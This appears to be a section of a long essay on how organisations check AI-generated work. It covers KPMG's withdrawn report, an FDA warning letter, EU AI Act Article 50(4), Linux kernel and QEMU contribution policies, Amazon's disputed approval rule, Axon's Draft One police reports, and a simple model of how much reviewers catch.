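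GPTZero has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but its findings about KPMG have independent support. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after four organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, told the *Financial Times* that the report's claims about their use of AI were wrong. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the newspaper also verified GPTZero's findings. KPMG could have checked each case study by asking the organisation it was about.

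Both reports appear to have been publicity for the firms, so no client could demand a refund. The KPMG report was public from October 2025 until its withdrawal in June 2026.

### Purolea's factory procedures

Federal rules require US drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit, and 21 CFR 211.22(c) makes that unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule is decades older than generative AI and applies however the company produced these documents.

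Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory in October 2025, and the agency sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). According to the letter, the company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets the standards a drug must meet, and a master production record is the recipe workers follow for each batch. An error in either can affect every package the factory sells.

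The FDA told Purolea that a company using AI to create such documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules, and that the failure to do so "is a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c)". The letter does not identify a false statement in any of the AI-drafted documents, and the FDA did not need one to find a violation. Courts, by contrast, usually examine a lawyer's checking only after somebody has found a fake case. A regulator that can act on the missing review alone can intervene before anyone is hurt.

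The letter does describe one important omission. Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

A reviewer who also did not know about the requirement would not have caught the omission. A current model would very probably mention process validation, but only if the company asked what it must do before selling a drug. The FDA therefore said that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The agency also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant.

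Purolea would have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. The investigator found insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not reviewed batch records before releasing the drugs. We therefore can't tell how the FDA would treat a clean, well-run factory whose only fault was an AI-drafted procedure that no one had read.

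According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this is the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Manufacturing Chemist describes it as apparently the first to list misuse of AI as a manufacturing deficiency.

Purolea had already stopped production. In its letter, the FDA imposed no fine but warned that it might seize products or seek a court order if the company did not fix the violations. Some of Purolea's drugs were still on the market and within their expiry dates, so customers bore the risk until the company verified that those drugs met their specifications. The FDA asked how it would do this.

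The letter sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, so a quality manager could approve procedures as fast as Cigna's doctors denied claims. But drug makers also have process validation and batch testing, which compare the procedure with the actual drug, so a mistake the reviewer misses may still show up in the laboratory. Purolea had skipped those steps too. Most consulting reports get no such test, so catching their mistakes depends more on the person who reads them.

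### Reviewed text under the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human review a way to avoid labelling AI-generated text. Article 50(4) of its AI Act applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations and professionals that use AI systems. If they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must disclose that AI generated or altered it. They need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (Human oversight of high-risk AI systems comes under a different provision, Article 14.)

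The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, confirm that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change this date. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its official guidelines on 20 July, but said that it would formally adopt them, and that they would become applicable, only when every language version was ready. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the Act.

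The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a fairly high standard for review. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy, running an automated review or giving cursory approval does not count. One of the Commission's examples of failure is a website where a second AI system reviews AI-generated articles before a human editor corrects the grammar.

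Under the guidelines, any substantive change that an AI system makes after the human review cancels the exemption. Deloitte's experience in Australia shows why the rule is sensible. Its team regarded the last AI step as formatting, but the tools produced titles of books that do not exist. A publisher that lets a model tidy an approved text cannot know whether the changes are substantive unless someone compares the two versions.

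Article 50(4) would be hard to apply to a similar report for a European government. It does not cover a consultant's private advice to a client, because the advice is unpublished. If a ministry put the report on its website, the text would probably be covered. But a ministry that only publishes a report is not a deployer, and the firm that used the AI does not control the website. The Commission suggests that deployers use contracts to make sure that labels reach the public.

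The law also allows a firm to sign. Employees who use AI under their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, and a company can hold editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the public should be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility. The name given can be a company's or a job title, so the person who checked the facts can remain anonymous.

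The guidelines' section on human review lists no records that would prove a review took place. Publishers may rely on their professional standards or sign up to a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A useful record would include the approved version, the reviewer's name and the sources the reviewer opened. Without one, a publisher accused of skipping the review has little evidence beyond its own claim that the review took place.

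The exemption gives publishers a reason to check their text, and it keeps careful work from carrying the same label as unread output, but it also gives them a reason to claim checks they haven't done. Suppose a news site publishes 40 AI-drafted articles a day and checking each one takes half an hour. The site needs 20 hours of checking a day, or between two and three full-time staff. Labelling the articles costs almost nothing but may put off readers. If the site skips both the check and the label, it avoids the wages and the risk of losing readers, unless a regulator finds out. PPC Land puts the maximum fine at 3% of turnover, which would far exceed the wages saved, but a regulator may never have reason to look at an article without an obvious mistake.

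A publisher claims the European exemption by leaving off the label. Unlike the certificate that the Fifth Circuit rejected, the exemption requires no statement, so a publisher can misuse it without lying. Readers who see no label cannot tell whether a person wrote the article, a person checked it, or the publisher broke the law.

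## Accepting responsibility for AI-written code

Linux kernel developers stopped requiring a label on AI-assisted code in the autumn of 2026, but they still require a person's signature on every change. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people contribute to it, and many have never met.

A developer proposes a change to the Linux kernel by e-mailing a patch, which shows the lines of code to remove and add, to a public mailing list. Other developers comment, and the author often sends a revised version. Automated systems build the kernel with the patch and run tests. The maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel then accepts the patch and passes it on, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, eventually merges it into the main version.

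### What "Signed-off-by" certifies

People who handle a patch add lines to it with their names. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* gives each kind of line its own meaning:

| Line | What the named person asserts |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | I helped develop this patch or passed it along, and I certify where it came from |
| Tested-by | I tested it successfully in some environment |
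| Reviewed-by | I carried out a technical review and know of no serious problem |
| Acked-by | I have at least looked at it and accept it, or the part that affects my code |

Someone who adds "Signed-off-by" to a contribution certifies the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, a short text that many open-source projects use. Signers certify that they wrote the contribution at least in part and have the right to submit it, that to the best of their knowledge it builds on work under a suitable open-source licence, or that they received it unmodified from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record of their contribution is public and permanent.

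The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) covers the right to submit code, not whether the code works, so a developer could honestly sign off on a patch that crashes the kernel. Linux kernel developers adopted the certificate to document the chain of who had submitted what, after the SCO Group claimed in the early 2000s that Linux used its code without permission.

"Reviewed-by" comes closer to a claim that someone has checked the patch, but reviewers expressly do not guarantee that it will work. The kernel's system is still clearer than a single signature on a report, because anyone can see who claims to have tested a patch and who only passed it on.

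### The kernel's rules on AI

The Linux kernel's developers took some time to agree on a policy on AI-written code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pressed for one at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, says AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. The DCO itself doesn't mention this duty to review.

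The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the submission without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask the submitter to explain the code. This is a good rule because a maintainer can test the submitter's understanding before accepting the patch, whereas "I have reviewed this" is hard to disprove. However, a submitter can get around the test by pasting the maintainer's question into a model and sending back the answer.

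Levin had an early dispute of this kind in December 2025, when he posted a draft patch for what he took to be a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The patch named Claude Opus 4.5 as an assistant. One developer thanked him for the detailed write-up. Another, Matthew Wilcox, called it very convincingly worded and "hallucinated". Levin (2025) answered that he had spent a few hours on the problem because it was blocking his testing, and he posted the log of the failed test. The failure was evidently real, so the argument was about the explanation. Levin had marked the patch as a request for comments, and two people who knew the code looked at it, which is how the process should work. But a wrong explanation that reads well takes up more of their time than a clumsy one.

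The current policy is meant to move some of that work back to the submitter. An AI assistant that finds a significant bug should attempt a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. It must then write a fix, build it and verify it, and state plainly what it could not test. It must never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Tom's Hardware reports in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that one reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code has stepped down over the time lost to poor AI patches.

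### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

The policy at first required an "Assisted-by" line naming the model. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the line was meant to help developers find the affected code if a court ruling cast doubt on one model's output, or if a model turned out to have tended to produce a particular kind of security flaw. He could not say whether the line would ever prove useful for either purpose.

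In July the developer Christian Brauner proposed a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" line, arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines. But two participants in the mailing-list discussion used the information to decide how to review a patch, and one also used it to set priorities. According to another message, though, the same label could cover both a patch generated from a single prompt and one its author had carefully reviewed.

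By October, Levin was proposing to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the label, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. The latter had a reason to if labelled patches would be reviewed last. Maintainers could learn little from a missing label, just as readers in Europe can learn little from an unlabelled article.

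The maintainers agreed to drop the label at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and the policy no longer mentions it. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change, because the guidelines on tool-generated content still ask contributors to disclose which tools they used, for which parts, and how they tested the result. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report of the meeting that says maintainers still wanted to know how a patch was made, but wanted this in the cover letter rather than the permanent changelog. This is sensible, because reviewers need the information while they are deciding. LPAR objects that nobody will later be able to tell whether AI caused a defect. That is a real loss, but a label on only a tenth of the changes would have been a poor guide.

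Torvalds has little patience with restrictions on tools, but he expects developers to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. In November, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of Linux 7.4.

### A ban based on the same certificate

The QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates one computer inside another, also requires contributors to sign the DCO, but it reached the opposite conclusion. Under a policy adopted in June 2025, it declines any contribution believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. According to the policy, contributors can certify the DCO only if they understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and that status is legally unsettled for a model's output.

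QEMU has a point about the certificate's wording. A developer who asks a model for a function can't tell whether the code it returns reproduces somebody else's. The kernel's policy leaves that risk with the person who signs. But the certificate covers earlier work only to the best of the signer's knowledge, and human programmers also half-remember code they have read elsewhere. The kernel's reading is therefore defensible too, and courts may eventually settle the question.

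QEMU's rule does not depend on the quality of AI-written code, so better models do not weaken the argument for it. They do make the rule harder to enforce. If kernel contributors often left off a one-line label, some QEMU contributors will presumably not mention their AI use when disclosing it would get their code rejected. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count.

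### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Companies can order their programmers to get approval in a way that a volunteer project can't. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app had outages lasting almost six hours, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes customers who could not check out, see prices or get into their accounts.

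The *Financial Times* then obtained internal documents. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the new requirement was a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

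Amazon disputes most of this. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It attributed that incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It described the meeting about the outages as a routine weekly review and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers.

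The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because an engineer who follows an agent's advice and writes the code by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of the meeting document, and the later one did not include the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes". The deletion could be a correction or an attempt to limit embarrassment, and no public evidence establishes which. It is also unclear whether the approval rule ever existed, because the company's denial directly contradicts the reports.

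Such a rule would have done little to prevent the incident as Amazon describes it. A senior engineer reviewing the change would have seen competent code based on a false belief about Amazon's systems. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date or to ask where the junior engineer got the idea. The rule would also apply only to changes that engineers admitted were AI-assisted, and the kernel's experience with its label is not encouraging.

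Reviewing every change also takes time. If a senior engineer approves the work of six juniors, each producing five AI-assisted changes a day, spending fifteen minutes on each change would take seven and a half hours a day. That would make one of the company's best engineers a full-time approver. More likely, the reviews would get shorter. Requiring approval only for the few changes that could take down the checkout would take far less time and do more good.

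### How AI changes the reviewer's work

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more changes. The average change was 154% larger and spent 91% longer in review, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

If both increases apply to the same team, its reviewers receive about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54 ≈ 5). Review time normally includes the wait for a reviewer to start, so the 91% may largely reflect a longer queue rather than more careful reading. The figures are correlations, and teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways. A 9% rise in bugs alongside so many more changes could mean fewer bugs per change.

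CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, ran its tool on 470 changes to open-source projects for its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). Of these changes, 320 were written with AI. The tool flagged an average of 10.83 issues per AI-assisted change and 6.45 per other change. Flagged issues are not confirmed defects. Some changes counted as human-written were probably AI-assisted but unlabeled, in which case the true gap would be larger. The ratio is also out of date, because current models write better code than those of 2025.

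Neither company measured the human reviewers' detection rate.

### Tests, staged release and rollback

If reviewers can't read five times as much code, they might reasonably stop trying to read all of it. Programmers can instead run the code and see what happens, which surveyors and lawyers mostly can't do with their work. An automated test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A staged release gives a new version to a few users first, and a rollback restores the old version if something goes wrong.

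Suppose an online shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and a faulty change makes one order in twenty fail. If the shop releases the change to everyone and needs six hours to fix it, 30,000 orders fail. If it releases the change to 1% of customers, notices the errors and rolls back after ten minutes, about eight fail. More careful code review would not realistically reduce the damage that much.

The method is much worse at catching rare faults. If the change spoils one order in 10,000, the ten-minute trial has less than a 2% chance of including a bad order. The shop would then release the change to everyone and lose about 240 orders a day until somebody noticed. Monitoring can also miss a fault that raises no error, such as charging the wrong tax on orders that still go through.

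Tests have a similar weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. Say a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the model takes this to mean 30 days from the order. It writes code that refuses a return 31 days after the order, and a test that checks for that refusal. The test passes, and a customer whose parcel took a week to arrive is wrongly refused a refund. To catch the error, a person only needs to read the test, which is much shorter than the code, and compare it with the shop's policy. The mathematicians who use Lean do something similar when they read the statement of a theorem and leave the proof to the computer.

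The kernel's reproducers also offer some protection. A reproducer that crashes the old kernel but not the repaired one is known to detect the fault, unlike a test that has only ever passed, which may detect nothing.

Automated tests can miss problems that would lead a maintainer to reject a change. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-generated changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. Some objections were about code quality rather than whether the code worked, and the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to comments.

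More recently, in October 2026, Torvalds posted a patch series to relieve a bottleneck that occurs when many processors read the same file. Slashdot quotes reports that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself and saw a 23-fold improvement in an artificial one, though he cautioned that no real workload would gain that much. Other developers then found a race condition and raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before.

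A test can run a million times without exposing a race condition if the timing that triggers it never occurs. Torvalds knows the kernel as well as anyone and had directed the work, but other people had to find the fault. They found it before the code reached any users, so it only took up some developers' time.

Some of those extra readers are now AI models. Posch describes a bot called Sashiko that reviews kernel patches, and reports that Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, has secured a budget for AI review. The reviewers run several leading models on each patch to filter out false reports of problems. This is better than the patent lawyer Brian Mitchell's request for a second AI opinion, because these models are given the code itself. They may still miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

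### What a programmer can undo

A lighter sign-off is defensible for much software because a mistake caught early does little harm. Engineers can often restore a website to the previous day's version in minutes, but no one can undo a walkway collapse or the months a patient goes without treatment after a wrongful denial. If someone is monitoring the software and an error would do little harm before it is caught, it makes sense to spend less time reading each line and more time making sure that the rollback works.

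In other software, a bad change can do harm that restoring the old code does not undo, such as deleting records, sending payments to the wrong account or letting someone steal data. Torvalds can quickly remove a bad patch from the kernel, but not from the phones and routers that already run it, some of which will never receive another update. Kernel maintainers therefore have more reason than a shopping site's developers to insist that people understand each change.

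If a change can be undone, the person approving it could sign a different statement from "I have reviewed this code", confirming that they have tried the rollback, naming the person who will watch the release, and specifying what would make that person stop it. A colleague can check each of these in a few minutes. Any mistake would still harm the first few customers, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to test the change, so the company should at least compensate them for their losses.

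## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A faulty police report is harder to undo than a faulty software update, because prosecutors use the report to decide whether to charge someone, and a defendant may plead guilty before anyone compares it with other evidence. In minor cases, the report is often the only account that lawyers and judges see apart from the defendant's, according to *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper by Stanley (2024) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

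If the case goes to trial, the officer may have to swear to the report in court. Unlike a lawyer, who can sign a brief about events they never saw, an officer who signs a report also claims to have witnessed the events and to remember them. Checking the text afterwards cannot fully replace that memory.

### How Draft One works

Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One in April 2024. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can ask for a draft five minutes later. The officer chooses the recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can also type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes a first-person narrative, normally 300 to 500 words long, which the officer edits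 and submits.

Draft One uses only the audio from body-camera footage. A gesture or a smell of alcohol will be missing from the draft unless somebody mentioned it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do. The software can also pick up sounds unrelated to the incident. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells a story from Heber City, Utah, where Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background and the draft described the officer turning into a frog.

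Prosecutors in King County, Washington, saw an otherwise excellent AI-drafted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Such an error is worrying because someone could sign the report without noticing it.

### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | Is it optional? | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | No | Fill in or delete every blank |
| Inserted errors | Yes, and off unless the department enables it | Delete absurd sentences |
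| Minimum editing | Yes, and the department can choose a warning instead of a block | Change 10% to 40% of the words |
| Acknowledgement | No, but the department can reword it | Type their name under a statement |

The blanks appear where the transcript lacks something the report needs. A sample in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) has a blank for any safety advice given to a driver. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Axon staff, argues that having to edit each blank gives officers a reason to read the rest. Blanks do show where the text is weak, which AI drafts usually fail to do. But they mark only the gaps the model detected, so it would not have put one beside the name of the absent officer.

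The inserted errors are meant to catch officers who don't read the draft at all. One of Axon's examples describes an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels". The software won't release the report until the officer has deleted every inserted error. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most departments have declined the feature.

Even where departments use this feature, an officer can find a planted squirrel by skimming the report, without comparing it with the recording. The feature therefore tests whether the officer read the report, not whether they verified it. A harder test would change the colour of a car or the hand that held a bottle. Because the software plants the errors, it could record whether the officer found them and remove any that were left. However, an officer who later has to testify might remember a plausible false detail. Departments could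 avoid this by testing officers on old recordings from closed cases.

The minimum-editing rule is a poor test of attention. With a 10% minimum, an officer must change about 40 words of a 400-word draft. Moving or deleting words counts, so shifting a paragraph could be enough. Another officer might listen to the whole recording, correct one wrong name, and be told to make more changes. The rule will also become a worse test as the drafts improve. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each department's usual edits to style and formatting, so that officers have fewer to make. That would spare officers some tedious work, but it would also leave them fewer easy edits to count toward the minimum.

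In the default acknowledgement, officers state that they reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. This promise is more specific than most signatures in other professions carry, but its weakness is that it relies on recollection. Stanley argues that reading an account of an event can change what a person remembers, and that an AI draft may include something the camera recorded but the officer didn't hear. An officer could then sincerely confirm a memory that came from the draft. Stanley would rather have officers dictate their own account, let software tidy it up, and keep the recording of the dictation. Draft One can now work from dictation alone, but it doesn't store the dictation.

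Axon also blocks drafts for felonies and arrests by default. Departments can lift the block, and Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most departments using the product had lifted it.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these safeguards makes officers catch more errors. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards meant to stop them from submitting drafts unread.

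Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports written with and without Draft One. The experts, who did not know which reports were which, rated the Draft One reports higher for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but they did not rate accuracy.

The ACLU describes a later independent study in which 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, but rated those significantly less accurate, a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. This is limited evidence because they judged how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they were accurate, and because accuracy was one of five qualities they rated. If Draft One affected none of the five, and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least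 one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

### The Manchester trial

Departments buy Draft One mainly to save time. Axon advertised a claim from Fort Collins, Colorado, that the product cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues give a smaller saving of about 22 minutes per report, or 42%, which also came from users.

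In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They published their analysis plan in advance and assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video that stressed careful review. The researchers used computer timestamps to measure how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission.

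Adams and colleagues found no significant saving. In the main analysis, Draft One reports took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so the result is compatible with a large saving or a large increase. A few extremely long reports probably caused most of the uncertainty. When the researchers left out the longest 5%, Draft One reports took about 3 minutes more, with a standard error of 3.5. This result is compatible with a saving of roughly 4 minutes at most on a report that normally took 47, which is far below 42% or 82%. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant saving.

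Draft One saved no time partly because officers still have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence themselves. According to Techdirt, the Manchester officers also spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material from the drafts, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts. The lack of a saving is partly good news, because it suggests that they were reviewing the drafts. A department that has already counted on saving 20 minutes a report may press officers to spend less time on that review.

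Most of the officers still believed that Draft One was faster, according to Techdirt. If officers can misjudge how long they spent on a report, their assurances that they reviewed it carefully deserve some doubt too. The trial tested the 2024 version, and a better model might produce drafts that need less correction.

### What happened to the first draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police departments. It found that Draft One saved neither the model's first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the model had written or what the officer had changed.

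The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports drafted with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure in each one, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 from about four months.

Axon had already explained at a round table that it did not store the first draft "by design". Its product manager said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon executive compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed by hand. EFF convincingly answers that every version an officer types comes from the same witness, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and the model.

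Suppose a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture", one of EFF's examples. The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model, which had only the audio, may have guessed it from angry words and the officer left it in. The sentence reads the same either way, although it would be eyewitness evidence in the first case and worthless in the second. The video may settle it if the camera was pointing the right way. Otherwise only the officer can explain where the sentence came from, perhaps months later and with a strong reason to blame the software if the sentence is false. Running the audio through Draft One again would not help much, because the model might write something different.

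### Why King County refused

The missing draft can also hurt an honest officer, which was one reason the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office gave in September 2024 for refusing all police narratives written with AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes it as the first prosecutor's office to publicly announce such a policy.

In a memo obtained by GeekWire, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor there, acknowledged that departments were short of staff and reports take a long time to write. But he expected officers on deadline to miss small errors and then certify the reports under penalty of perjury. When a defence lawyer exposed an error, the officer would blame the AI but have no draft to prove it. Prosecutors have to tell the defence about evidence that damages a police witness's credibility, so one false report could undermine an officer's testimony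 in later cases. Clark also objected that Axon did not track how many errors Draft One made or how many of them officers corrected. Public tools like ChatGPT were a separate problem because officers are not allowed to share confidential police information with them.

Axon replied that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation and that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. The review requirement does not address Clark's worry that officers would review the reports and still miss things.

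One weakness of a ban is that prosecutors may not know when a report violates it. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) covers a *Mother Jones* investigation that found many departments were trying Draft One without disclosing it. Prosecutors elsewhere have focused on disclosure. Grigg reports in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies about it in November.

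### California's SB 524

California allows police to draft reports with AI under SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, every police agency must have a policy requiring AI-drafted reports to name the program used and to state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The law also covers programs that turn an officer's dictation into a narrative.

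Under SB 524, a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This presumably protects officers from having a model's mistake quoted against them in court as their own earlier statement.

EFF had warned that Draft One could not comply with the bill. Axon then scheduled a December 2025 release for a feature that stores the first draft. The feature is off by default, so California departments have to turn it on. They must also choose the deletion settings carefully, because one setting deletes a draft along with its recording, even if the report has to be kept longer. Axon also now offers departments a report on overall use of Draft One, which addresses part of EFF's complaint.

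The retained draft does not always show which words came from the officer and which from the model. If an officer types "he made a threatening gesture" into the box for extra details, Draft One works it into the first draft but does not store the note. The log shows only that the officer added something. North Carolina's guidelines for engineers call for records of a model's inputs as well as its outputs, but the only input SB 524 covers is the footage. Keeping the officer's notes as well would let reviewers see which details the officer added.

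If a first draft contains an error that the signed report doesn't, that is good evidence that the officer reviewed it. If the two are identical, the officer may have checked an accurate draft or signed it without reading it. Across many reports, though, first drafts could show how well officers catch errors. Suppose a department compares 200 first drafts with their recordings and finds 100 errors, 30 of which are still in the signed reports. Its officers would have caught 70% of the errors.

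SB 524 sets no penalty for an agency that loses its drafts and does not bar the resulting reports from court. No public count shows how many agencies comply. San Diego's police banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but on 31 July they asked companies about software to help write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The department hopes the software will help officers answer calls faster and estimates that the contract would cost between $500,000 and $3 million. A trial like Manchester's would show whether the software saves time, and reviewers could use the drafts that California now requires agencies to keep to see what officers missed.

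## Experiments on how well people check AI drafts

No California police agency appears to have published how often its officers catch errors in AI drafts. Researchers have estimated this rate for other reviewers, mostly doctors, by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### What a detection rate is worth

Suppose a document makes n claims, each wrong with probability e, and the reviewer finds a share d of the errors. Each claim in the signed version is then wrong with probability e(1 − d). If the errors are independent, the signed document contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

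Suppose a brief has 40 citations, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If nobody checks the brief, it has a 55% chance of containing an error. A reviewer who finds half the errors reduces this to 33%, and one who finds 90% reduces it to 8%. A model that made a tenth as many errors would also reduce it to 8%, without any checking.

Spot checks are weaker than they seem. If two of the 40 citations are wrong and a hurried signer opens ten at random, the signer has a 44% chance of opening at least one of the wrong ones.

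Better drafts can also make reviewers less careful. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a new model reduces e from 10% to 2%, but the reviewer, who now sees few errors, relaxes and d falls from 80% to 40%. The share of claims that are wrong after review falls from 2% to 1.2%. If the reviewer had stayed as alert as before, it would have fallen to 0.4%, so half the benefit of the better model is lost.

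Some relaxation is rational because checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for a single error in a draft. In the paper's main example, finding the error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time. To minimise the total time, the worker should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an unfound error has dropped to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The table applies this rule to three AI models of different quality.

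| Drafts with an error | Minutes worth spending on each draft | Errors found | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Moving from the first model to the second saves the worker eight minutes per draft but doesn't benefit the client. The client benefits only once the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

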